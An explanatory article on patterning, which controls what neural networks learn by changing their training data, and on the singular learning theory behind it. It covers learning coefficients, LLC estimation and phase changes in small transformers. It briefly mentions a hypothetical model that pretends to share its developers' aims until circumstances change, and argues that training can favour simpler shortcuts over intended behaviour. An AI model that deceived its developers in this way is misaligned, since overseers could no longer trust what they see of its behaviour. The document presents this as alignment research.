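# Controlling what neural networks learn by changing their training data: methods based on singular learning theory

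## What it means to control learning through training data

Patterning is a method for choosing a neural network's training data so that the network forms a particular internal structure, or learns one rule rather than another. Wang and Murfet (2026) introduced the method in *Patterning* and first tested it on small models. They derived it from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Developers have long changed training data to change what a network does, mostly by trial and error. They collect more examples of one kind, remove another kind, and train again. Patterning replaces much of that guesswork with calculation. Researchers take measurements on a trained network, use them to work out which examples to emphasise or play down, and retrain.

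### How a network learns from data

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The small language model in Wang and Murfet's experiments has 3 million of them, and the larger models of late 2026 have billions. For each training example the network assigns a probability to the correct answer, and the loss on that example is the negative logarithm of this probability. It comes to about 0.1 if the network gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it only 0.1. The training loss is the average over all $n$ examples,

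$$L_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the whole list of parameters and $\ell_j$ for the loss on example $j$.

Training lowers this average by gradient descent. Each step calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training a large model takes many thousands of steps. Each step normally uses only a small random batch of examples, and the parameters usually start from random values, so two runs on the same data can end with different parameter values.

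The data distribution is the relative frequency of the different examples a network trains on. Test data are examples from the same distribution that developers hold back from training to check that the network has learned something more general than the training set. Out-of-distribution data are inputs of a kind absent from the training data, so a good test score is little evidence of how well the network will handle them.

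Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and revises these lists layer by layer. At each position, each attention head computes how relevant every earlier position is and copies information from the relevant ones. Wang and Murfet's small model has two layers with eight heads each.

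A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the" appears again. Heads in an earlier layer have stored at each token a record of the token before it. Heads in a later layer attend to the token whose record matches the current "the", which is "cat", and raise the probability that "cat" comes next. Gradient descent produces this circuit because ordinary text is full of repetitions, and using them to predict the next token lowers the loss.

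### Two rules that fit the same data

Low loss does not show which rule a network has learned, because different rules can fit the same training data. Suppose a network must label three-digit numbers "yes" or "no", and its training data labels 812, 731, 640 and 921 "yes" and 128, 249, 307 and 416 "no". A size rule that labels numbers of 500 or more "yes" fits these examples perfectly, and so does a digit rule that labels a number "yes" when its first digit is larger than its last. The two rules disagree on 619, which the size rule labels "yes" and the digit rule labels "no", and on 431, where the labels are reversed.

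More data of the same kind would not help. Of the 900 three-digit numbers, the two rules agree on 650 and disagree on 250. If the training set contained only numbers from the 650, a network could follow either rule, reach a loss close to zero and pass any test made from the same source. Only out-of-distribution numbers, drawn from the 250, would expose the difference. Because training involves chance, some runs might end with the size rule and others with the digit rule. Victoria Li and colleagues found this kind of split in 2025 in networks they trained to judge strings of brackets, and Wang and Murfet later used the same task to test patterning. In a setting like this, controlling learning means controlling how often training produces each rule.

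Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders of the research group Timaeus, argues that training data determine a network's internal structure, which in turn determines what the network does in use. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) identifies a difficulty at each step. Networks with different internal structures can reach the same loss, so the loss does not reveal the structure. Networks that behave identically on the training distribution can also behave differently in use. His example is a hypothetical model that pretends to share its developers' aims and looks the same as a sincere model until circumstances change. Networks can also diverge without any deception if the training set leaves out the cases that would distinguish them.

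Hoogland favours changing the data over changing the network's design because, he argues, one design trained on different datasets gives completely different models, whereas different designs trained on the same data often arrive at very similar internal representations. He also points out that developers make models well behaved largely by applying familiar training methods to different data. For example, next-word prediction on internet text yields a general language model, and the same procedure on sample answers yields a model that follows instructions. This is persuasive as a broad comparison, but the data do not decide everything. In the bracket task, Li and colleagues found that the proportion of networks with each rule also depended on the architecture, the random starting values and regularisation (a penalty that discourages large parameters).

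### Reading structure and writing it

Two opposite problems follow from this chain. In interpretability, researchers start with a trained network and try to find what structure it has learned from its data. They might look for the induction circuit, or try to determine whether a network that sorts numbers uses the size rule or the digit rule. In patterning, they start with the structure they want and try to find data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call patterning the dual of interpretability, in a fairly exact sense. They measure how a trained network's parts would respond to small shifts in the data and put the responses in a table. The table shows which data drive which parts, and solving it like a set of simultaneous equations gives the shift in the data that should bring about a chosen response.

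Patterning can therefore target only structures that some measurable quantity distinguishes, and it cannot move a target that none of the available data affects. The predicted response is also exact only for very small changes to the data. Useful changes are larger, and only experiments can show whether the prediction still holds for them.

The targets have become less specific over time. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet targeted a known circuit and known rules. Eight months later, in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) targeted a set of benchmark scores, trying to make a reward model (a network trained on human preferences to score responses) less biased towards long and heavily formatted answers. They reason that such a bias reflects how the network computes its scores, so measurements around the trained parameters should detect it. Targeting benchmark scores makes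 the method easier to apply, since benchmarks exist for many faults and few circuits are known. It also gives up some of the original ambition, because a better benchmark score does not show which internal mechanism has changed.

Patterning has a different goal from ordinary data curation, in which developers select data to improve overall performance. Wang and Murfet want to decide which mechanism forms, even when the candidate mechanisms perform equally well on everything the developers can test.

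### Ways of changing the data

Developers can add examples, remove them, rewrite them, or reweight them. In the number task, adding would mean putting 619 into the training set with the label "yes", which counts directly against the digit rule. Removing would mean dropping 416. A developer who turned 416 into 419 would be rewriting. Reweighting leaves every example as it is and changes only how much each one counts in the loss:

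$$L_n^{\rho}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_j\,\ell_j(w).$$

When every weight $\rho_j$ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the average loss as a second copy of the example, and a weight of 0 removes the example.

Wang and Murfet used all four. To influence the induction circuit, they gave the tokens most closely tied to it a weight of 0, 2 or 4 instead of 1. In the bracket task, they generated more strings of the types they had identified by measurement. They also rewrote text in two side experiments, shrinking long runs of spaces to a single space in one and replacing about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 in the other. They chose both rewrites by eye from a map of how the network responds to different tokens, so the side experiments test whether data shape structure, not whether the calculation works.

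The calculation only assigns weights to existing examples. When the useful examples are rare, a person has to recognise what they have in common and produce more of them, as Wang and Murfet did with the brackets. A calculated weight can also be negative, which means training the network away from that example. Each training example for a reward model is a pair of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and Wang and colleagues handled negative weights by swapping the two. Strictly speaking, this rewrites the example rather than only reweighting it, and they describe it as a heuristic.

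In the number task, reweighting the 650 numbers where the rules agree cannot add a number where they disagree. If a developer knows that the rules disagree on 619, adding it to the training data is simpler than reweighting. Hoogland describes a harder situation, in which nobody knows beforehand where two solutions will disagree. It would then be valuable to favour one rule using only examples that both rules get right. Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect that this can work. An example that both rules answer correctly can still constrain the parameters behind one rule more tightly than those behind the other, and training tends to favour the less constrained solution.

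Developers can also change how often they draw each kind of example, which on average has the same effect as reweighting. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, did this with a 15-million-parameter transformer. Its training examples were 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty cells, each containing a connected cluster of filled cells that ran from bottom to top. The grids varied in density, and measurements during training suggested that the network could learn the bottom-to-top requirement more easily from the sparser ones. When the researchers retrained the network on different mixtures, it learned to generate tall clusters sooner if they increased the share of sparse grids and later if they increased the share of dense ones. They chose the direction of each change by reading a curve, not by solving for a weight on each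 example, so the result supports the measurements more than the inverse calculation on which patterning depends.

Developers can change the data once, before training starts, or keep adjusting it while training runs. Wang and Murfet call these one-off and online interventions. They made one-off changes, as did Wang and colleagues and Hitchcock and colleagues. The name "one-off" is slightly misleading, because the researchers first need a trained network to measure, and then use the corrected data in a second training run. Online control would let them act while a structure is still forming. Wang and Murfet compare this to the growth of an embryo, where a small chemical change at the right moment can decide what a cell becomes. They say that the full promise of patterning lies in online control, but they left it to future work in their January paper.

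### Who works on it, and since when

Most of this research comes from Timaeus, a non-profit that set out to apply singular learning theory to AI safety, and from its collaborators. Daniel Murfet, who directed its research, was a professor of algebraic geometry. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, he said he came to the subject through the work of Sumio Watanabe, the Japanese mathematician who invented the theory, some years before he became interested in AI safety. In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and other Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a larger non-profit that first launched as Sequent. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has pledged it $160 million.

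The main steps so far are these:

- 2009: Watanabe set out the theory in his book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.
- 2022: Susan Wei, Murfet and colleagues argued that deep neural networks are the kind of model the theory describes.
- 2023: Timaeus formed, with singular learning theory and the study of how networks develop during training as its first subjects.
- April 2025: Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a network's parts respond to small shifts in the data.
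- August 2025: Wang, Baker, Andrew Gordon and Murfet used susceptibilities to follow a small language model through its training.
- January 2026: Wang and Murfet published the method of patterning, with tests on the induction circuit and the bracket task.
- June 2026: Resolution began work.
- September 2026: Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters.
- November 2026: Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities to choose training data for a model of a physical system.

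Only a small group of researchers does this work. Wang and Murfet co-authored both patterning papers, and Hitchcock, who did his study at the University of Melbourne and the Australian research agency CSIRO, has since moved to Resolution.

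## Singular learning theory: why some solutions are preferred

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect one rule over another even when both fit the training data equally well, as in the number task. Sumio Watanabe's 2009 book shows that the outcome depends on how many parameter settings near each solution do almost as well. His theorems are about Bayesian learning, an idealised procedure that differs from gradient descent, so applying them to trained networks requires a further assumption.

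### Prior and posterior

Bayesian learning does not produce a single parameter setting. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution $\varphi(w)$ over all the settings before any data arrive. It ends with the posterior, which multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting assigns to the data. Since the loss is a negative log probability, a setting with average loss $L_n(w)$ assigns $n$ independent examples a probability of $\exp(-nL_n(w))$. The posterior is therefore

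$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w),$$

where $D_n$ is the dataset and $Z_n$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two settings have the same prior density and average losses that differ by 0.01. After 100 examples the better one is 2.7 times as probable as the other, and after 1,000 examples about 22,000 times.

Physicists use the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, for the probabilities of a system's states at a fixed temperature (Elliott and Murfet, 2026, *Susceptibilities and Patterning*). In singular learning theory, the loss takes the place of the energy, and much of the theory's vocabulary comes from this parallel.

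Parameters vary continuously, so any single setting has posterior probability zero, and we can only compare regions. A region's posterior probability depends on how low the loss is there and how large the low-loss part is. A large region with slightly higher loss can have more posterior probability than a small region with lower loss.

### Regular and singular models

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if no two parameter settings give the same probability distribution and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means that a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the predictions in proportion. All other models are singular. Fitting a straight line to points is a regular problem, because any change of slope or height gives a different line.

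In a regular model the loss near the best setting has the shape of a bowl. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on that setting, and the number of parameters, $d$, measures the model's complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, rests on this result. It scores a model by its total loss plus $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.)

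Neural networks are singular. A tiny network that multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$ outputs $abx$, so doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. The same freedom to rescale exists at every ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that such rescalings would be a boring technicality on their own, because they exist throughout the parameter space. He is more interested in freedoms that differ from one solution to another.

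The tiny network also has a singularity when the correct output is always zero. Every setting with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is then perfect, and these settings form two lines that cross at the origin. At most points on the lines, the parameters can move along one direction without raising the loss. At the crossing they can move along either of two directions, but moving along both at once raises the loss. This crossing is the singularity, and no bowl approximates the loss around it.

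Singularity makes a model harder to interpret. In a regular model, each parameter has a definite role, so inspecting the parameters shows what the model has learned. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes that this is not true of singular models. Even a designer who can see every parameter cannot tell from them whether the network has learned what was intended.

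### The learning coefficient

Since counting parameters does not work for singular models, Watanabe measures volume instead. Let $L(w)$ be the average loss over the whole data distribution, as opposed to a particular sample, and let $w^*$ be a setting that minimises it. The volume of near-optimal settings, weighted by the prior, is

$$V(\epsilon) = \int_{L(w) < L(w^*) + \epsilon} \varphi(w)\,dw,$$

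where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance shrinks this volume, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ records by how much:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

When the tolerance is small, halving it divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) also interprets $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters well enough to halve the remaining error.

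In a regular model with $d$ parameters, suitable coordinates turn the excess loss into a sum of $d$ squares. The parameter settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whose volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. The learning coefficient is therefore $d/2$, which matches the complexity term in Schwarz's criterion.

With two parameters and the loss $(u+v)^2$, only the sum of the parameters matters, so the near-optimal settings form a strip along the line $u = -v$. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and its length hardly changes. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ therefore leaves 71% of the area, so $\lambda$ is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has $\lambda = 1$.

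The coefficient can fall further even if no direction is completely free. If the loss rises as $u^4$, the near-optimal settings are those with $|u| < \epsilon^{1/4}$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, $u$ can be up to 0.1 from the minimum, compared with 0.01 for a loss of $u^2$. Halving the tolerance leaves 84% of the volume, so $\lambda$ is 1/4.

The two crossing lines introduce one complication. If the loss is $(ab)^2$ and both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the near-optimal area is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon})$. The power of $\epsilon$ is again 1/2, but a logarithm now multiplies it. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the general form for small $\epsilon$:

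$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The multiplicity $m$, a whole number, is 2 for the crossing lines and 1 in the other cases above. It has a much smaller effect than $\lambda$.

Two rules simplify larger cases. When the loss is a sum of parts that depend on separate parameters, their coefficients add. When it is a product of such parts, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. Watanabe's 2012 paper includes a neural network with three parameters whose excess loss is $(ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$. Replacing $c$ with $s = c + ab$ gives $s^2 + a^2b^4$. The first term has coefficient 1/2. The second is a product of parts with coefficients 1/2 and 1/4, so its coefficient is 1/4. The total is 3/4, half of the 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

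Most losses don't separate this easily, so for them Watanabe relied on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It shows that, after a suitable change of coordinates, any analytic function (one that a power series describes around every point) can be written near each of its zeros as a product of powers of the coordinates times a nonzero factor. The exponents give $\lambda$, which is why it is always a rational number. The theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist, but they are hard to find for a realistic network. Mathematicians have exact values of $\lambda$ for only some families of models, and researchers have to estimate it by sampling for trained networks.

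### The local coefficient

The learning coefficient describes a whole parameter space, but choosing between two rules requires a coefficient for each. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda(w^*)$, by measuring volume only inside a ball around a solution $w^*$. The ball is small enough that no setting inside it has a lower loss than $w^*$. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains, the coefficient of any region is the smallest local coefficient in it, so enlarging the ball can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

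Murfet gives the example of a network with ten parameters. Near its best solution, the loss rises as a sum of ten squares, so the LLC is 5. Near a slightly worse solution, the loss rises as a sum of eight squares and doesn't change in the other two directions, so the LLC is 4.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. This matters because many older measures of a minimum's flatness use the loss's second derivatives, and rescaling a network's layers can change those derivatives without changing what the network computes.

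A low LLC means that a solution is simple for a particular network, but people may not find the same solution simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 that computes $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data come from $f_1$, the LLC is 1/2. If they come from $f_2$, it is 1/16, because near $w = 0$ the loss rises only as $w^{16}$. The lookup table is therefore much the simpler function for this model. They concede that the example is contrived and suspect that the two kinds of simplicity agree more closely in real networks. Without this conjecture, the theory does not predict that networks will learn rules that people find simple.

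### Free energy and the odds between two solutions

The free energy of a region $U$ is the negative logarithm of its unnormalised share of the posterior:

$$F_n(U) = -\log \int_U \exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

A lower free energy means a larger share. A rough argument shows how the learning coefficient enters. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, because the exponential is tiny there. The integral is therefore close to $\exp(-nL_n(w^*))$ times the volume of settings within about $1/n$ of the minimum. That volume is $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives

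$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

A proof also has to account for the randomness of the sample, which the rough argument ignores. Watanabe worked out the proof in stages between 1999 and 2010.

For two solutions $A$ and $B$, subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log odds:

$$\log\frac{p_n(A)}{p_n(B)} = n\,\big[L_n(B) - L_n(A)\big] + \big[\lambda(B) - \lambda(A)\big]\log n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

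Suppose the losses are equal, $\lambda$ is 10 for $A$ and 12 for $B$, and $n$ is one million. The first term vanishes, $\log n$ is 13.8, and the log odds are 2 × 13.8 = 27.6. Ignoring the smaller terms, $A$ is about a trillion times as probable as $B$. Watanabe calls this effect internal model selection. It requires no added penalty for complexity, because the preference for $A$ follows from the volumes.

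The example works only if the two solutions have equal loss on the actual sample. If they are equally good on average but make their errors on different examples, chance differences in $nL_n$ grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ and soon exceed a term in $\log n$. This problem doesn't arise if both rules give every training example the same probability, as they do in the number task when the network is equally confident under either rule.

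The simpler solution can also be more probable when its loss is higher. If its loss is higher by 0.0001 and its $\lambda$ is lower by 5, its log odds are $5\log n - 0.0001n$, which stays positive until $n$ is about 670,000. At one million examples the log odds are −31, and the solution with the lower loss has nearly all the probability. Watanabe describes this kind of change as a jump, because the posterior moves from one region of the parameter space to another instead of gradually narrowing around one point. He adds that such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

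Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, see a danger for AI alignment here. A complex solution may do what the developers intended while a simpler one takes a shortcut. Even if the training data singles out the intended behaviour as the best possible, the posterior can favour the shortcut until there are enough examples. A correct specification in the data would then not be enough.

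The solution with the most posterior weight also need not be the one that predicts best. Watanabe shows that the expected loss on new data from the same distribution exceeds the best achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$. In the second example, the accurate solution's extra complexity adds $5/n$ to its expected loss, which is less than its 0.0001 advantage once $n$ passes 50,000. Between 50,000 and 670,000 examples, the posterior therefore favours the solution that makes worse predictions. These results do not cover out-of-distribution behaviour. A low coefficient increases a rule's posterior weight whether or not it is the rule the developers want.

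### How the data change the preference

The data distribution determines the shape of the loss surface, and every solution's local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on that shape. Developers can therefore make one solution more likely relative to another using only examples that both get right.

Suppose a network has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, near each of two solutions, $A$ and $B$. On the original data, the loss rises as $u^2$ near both solutions and $v$ is free, so both have an LLC of 1/2 and neither has an advantage. The developers then add a new kind of example, which both solutions answer correctly. The loss on the new examples rises as $v^2$ near $A$ and as $u^2$ near $B$. Since $v$ is no longer free near $A$, the LLC of $A$ rises to 1, while that of $B$ stays at 1/2. This moves the log odds towards $B$ by $\frac{1}{2}\log n$. With a million examples, the shift is 6.9, a factor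 of 1,000. The bounded term reduces the effect if the new examples are rare. If they make up 1% of the data, the factor is nearer 100. Wang and Murfet build on this mechanism when they try to raise the LLC of an unwanted rule without changing that of the wanted rule.

Changing the positive weights of existing examples does not change the LLC of a solution that already fits every example as well as possible, so their claim that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum is too broad. Watanabe proves that if one excess loss is never more than a fixed multiple of another, its learning coefficient is no larger. Suppose no move away from a solution can lower the loss on any example, and a developer multiplies the examples' weights by factors between 1/2 and 4. The excess loss then changes everywhere by a factor within the same range, so the coefficient stays the same. Adding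 examples that the solution also fits as well as possible can raise its LLC, and removing examples can lower it.

Reweighting still affects the posterior through the bounded term. Quadrupling the weight of the examples that constrain $v$ halves the width of the low-loss region in that direction, which halves the odds of $A$ against $B$. This effect is small for one parameter, but if it happened in 100 independent directions, the log odds would change by 69, more than twice the 27.6 of the first example. In a network with millions of parameters, the bounded term could determine which solution the posterior favors, even though the formula treats it as negligible. Reweighting can also change estimates of the LLC, which researchers make at a finite $n$, even when the exact coefficient stays the same.

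### What is proved and what is assumed

Watanabe's free energy formula is a theorem that requires the parameters to lie in a bounded region, the prior to be nonzero at the solution, and the log probabilities to be analytic functions of the parameters. ReLU units break the analyticity condition as stated, because their output has a corner at zero. The theorem also requires relatively finite variance, which limits how much the difference in loss between a given parameter setting and the best one can vary across examples. This holds if the model is regular or if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe warns that it fails in general when neither is true, and the free energy then behaves differently.

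Language models are singular, and probably no setting of their parameters reproduces the distribution of human text exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data. They also point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that most can be relaxed case by case. The formula may therefore hold well beyond the cases the proofs cover, but for large language models this is a working assumption.

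The theorem also describes what happens as $n$ grows toward infinity while the network stays the same. Watanabe observes that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. At realistic dataset sizes, the smaller terms may matter. Murfet told Filan that, for this reason, theory alone could not show that the predicted jumps occur, even in toy systems.

The largest assumption in applying the theory is that training tends to end in regions to which the posterior gives high probability. A gradient descent run follows one path to one setting, without weighing regions by their volume. Wang and Murfet call the assumption a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and it has to be tested on trained networks. If the solution gradient descent reaches were unrelated to the posterior, a developer could raise the LLC of an unwanted rule and still get that rule just as often. Researchers often also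 assume that more training steps act like more data.

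## Testing the theory on trained networks, 2023 to early 2026

To test whether gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior, researchers needed a way to measure the LLC of a trained network, which Lau and colleagues devised in 2023. Murfet, Hoogland and their collaborators then used it to track networks during training. They started with an 18-parameter model, and by January 2026 they were studying an agent that learns from rewards.

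### Estimating the LLC

Near a solution with a low LLC, many small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Lau and colleagues turn this into a measurement by sampling parameter settings near the trained setting $w^*$ and averaging how far the loss rises. They draw the samples from a modified posterior,

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

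and their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]$ is the average training loss over the samples.

The factor $n\beta$ follows from the definition of the learning coefficient. If the volume of settings with excess loss below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, then, ignoring $\gamma$, the excess loss under the modified posterior has a probability density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. Its mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average rise by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

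An inverse temperature $\beta$ below 1 reduces the influence of the data, so the samples spread further. Lau and colleagues set $\beta$ to $1/\log n$ because Watanabe had proved that the average loss at this value reproduces the two leading terms of the free energy. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000. For a bowl with ten parameters, whose LLC is 5, the loss rises by 0.00007 on average, and an error of 0.00001 in that average changes the LLC estimate by 0.7.

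The term with $\gamma$ acts like a spring that pulls the samples back towards $w^*$. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* gives the usual rule for choosing its strength: that 2025 study sets $\gamma$ so that the samples cover the whole region around the minimum without reaching its neighbours. If the spring is too weak, the sampler can wander into a region of lower loss, and the estimate can even turn negative. If it is too strong, it hides the shape of the loss. In a direction where the loss rises as $hu^2/2$, the true contribution to $\lambda$ is 1/2, but the estimator gives

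$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

A direction in which $n\beta h$ equals $\gamma$ counts half as much as it should, and a much flatter one hardly counts. The estimate therefore depends on the scale researchers choose. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, criticises the spring as ad hoc.

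Exact sampling is impractical for a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from $w^*$, each step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \text{noise},$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss on a small random batch of examples, $\eta$ is the step size, and the noise is a fresh random number of variance $\eta$ for each parameter. The gradient pulls the parameters towards lower loss while the noise keeps them moving through the low-loss region. One step costs about as much as a step of training.

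If the step size is too small or there are too few steps, the samples do not spread far enough and the estimate comes out too low. Too large a step size causes numerical errors that push the estimate too high or make the run break down. Lau and colleagues recommend continuing the run until the loss stops climbing and discarding the samples from before that point. In their tests, they kept only the last tenth of each run.

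They checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Such a network computes a simple function, but its parameters interact in the same way as $a$ and $b$ in the network that outputs $abx$. Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact learning coefficients for this family. Across more than 500 randomly generated networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates followed the exact values closely, although the team had to retune the sampler for each size. The calculation with the spring provably estimates a coefficient, but it is still a conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC. Ordinary networks have no exact values to check against, so researchers mostly compare estimates made with the same settings and put less trust in the absolute numbers.

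### Phase changes in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares jumps in the posterior with jumps during gradient descent, using a model small enough to work out by hand. The network compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and is trained to reconstruct the six. It can represent each input as an arrow in the plane, and in its good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the pentagon solution, five inputs have arrows and the network does not represent the sixth, while in the hexagon solution all six have arrows.

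| Arrangement | Loss | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive offset for the ignored input | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The hexagon is more accurate and more complex than the plain pentagon. Its LLC is higher by 1.5 because it constrains three more parameters (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its offset), each of which adds 1/2. The free energy formula therefore predicts that the posterior favours the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful, with the switch near 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work at realistic sample sizes, at least in a model with 18 parameters. Below 400 examples they could no longer classify the samples reliably, so they advise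 against giving much weight to the agreement there.

They then trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly between them, and the level periods matched the polygons and their variants. The estimated LLC rose at each drop. They call the two curves opposing staircases, one going down in loss and the other up in complexity. As data accumulate, the posterior moves in the same order, toward lower loss and higher complexity.

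One important mismatch is that gradient descent never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, the switch that the team had predicted and confirmed in the posterior. Their longest recorded sequence ended at the pentagon with the positive offset. As the table shows, this arrangement has the same LLC as the hexagon and a higher loss, so neither leading term of the free energy favours it over the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment, for instance because a barrier of high loss separates the two.

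They therefore propose only the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some sample size. A jump in the posterior need not occur in training. The evidence for even this one-way connection is incomplete, since their analysis was inconclusive for two of the jumps they saw. The lack of a converse matters more for controlling which solution training ends in, because a change in the data could make the posterior favour a new solution without making gradient descent reach it.

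### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimator to two networks whose solutions nobody could list in advance. One was a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to infer a linear rule from the examples in its input. The team estimated the LLC repeatedly during training, smoothed the resulting curve, and drew a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in each network's behaviour and internal structure between the boundaries.

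The language model's curve had five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second, it learned common phrases of several tokens. The induction circuit formed during the third and fourth, with heads in earlier layers appearing before those in later layers. Most of the stages in both networks coincided with a change the researchers could identify, and retraining from different random starting values gave similar stages. In the smaller network, they also tried measures based on the loss's second derivatives, but these did not show the boundaries between stages clearly.

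In some stages, however, the LLC fell, which the simple account of falling loss and growing complexity does not predict. Hoogland and colleagues note that the smaller terms of the free energy could also affect the order of events. The LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues relied on a strong enough spring to give stable estimates, and described the link between the LLC and development as preliminary. Their result supports the LLC as a detector of structural change, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a preference for low LLC causes the change.

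A single number for a whole network also cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), by George Wang, Hoogland and others, therefore refines the LLC in two ways. The first varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head. The second measures the rise in loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the training distribution. In the same two-layer language model, the LLC curves of individual heads started out alike and then separated, with distinctive shapes for different types of head. Changing the data used to measure the loss helped the researchers see what each head was specialising in. By combining the two refinements, they could examine how strongly a given kind of text constrains a given head, which researchers later measured systematically using susceptibilities.

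### The argument of *You Are What You Eat*

In 2025 Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used these results in a position paper on AI alignment. They argue that fine-tuning on sample answers, training on human preferences, and having a model judge responses against written principles all work by changing the effective training data. Developers therefore control behaviour only through the two steps that Hoogland describes, from data to structure and from structure to behaviour, and they understand neither step well.

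They expect the posterior's bias toward simple solutions to be especially dangerous for alignment. Human values contain many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network may need a complex solution to represent them, while a shortcut that works on most training examples could be much simpler. They add that developers often compress finished models to run them on cheaper hardware, and that this gives up more accuracy for lower complexity.

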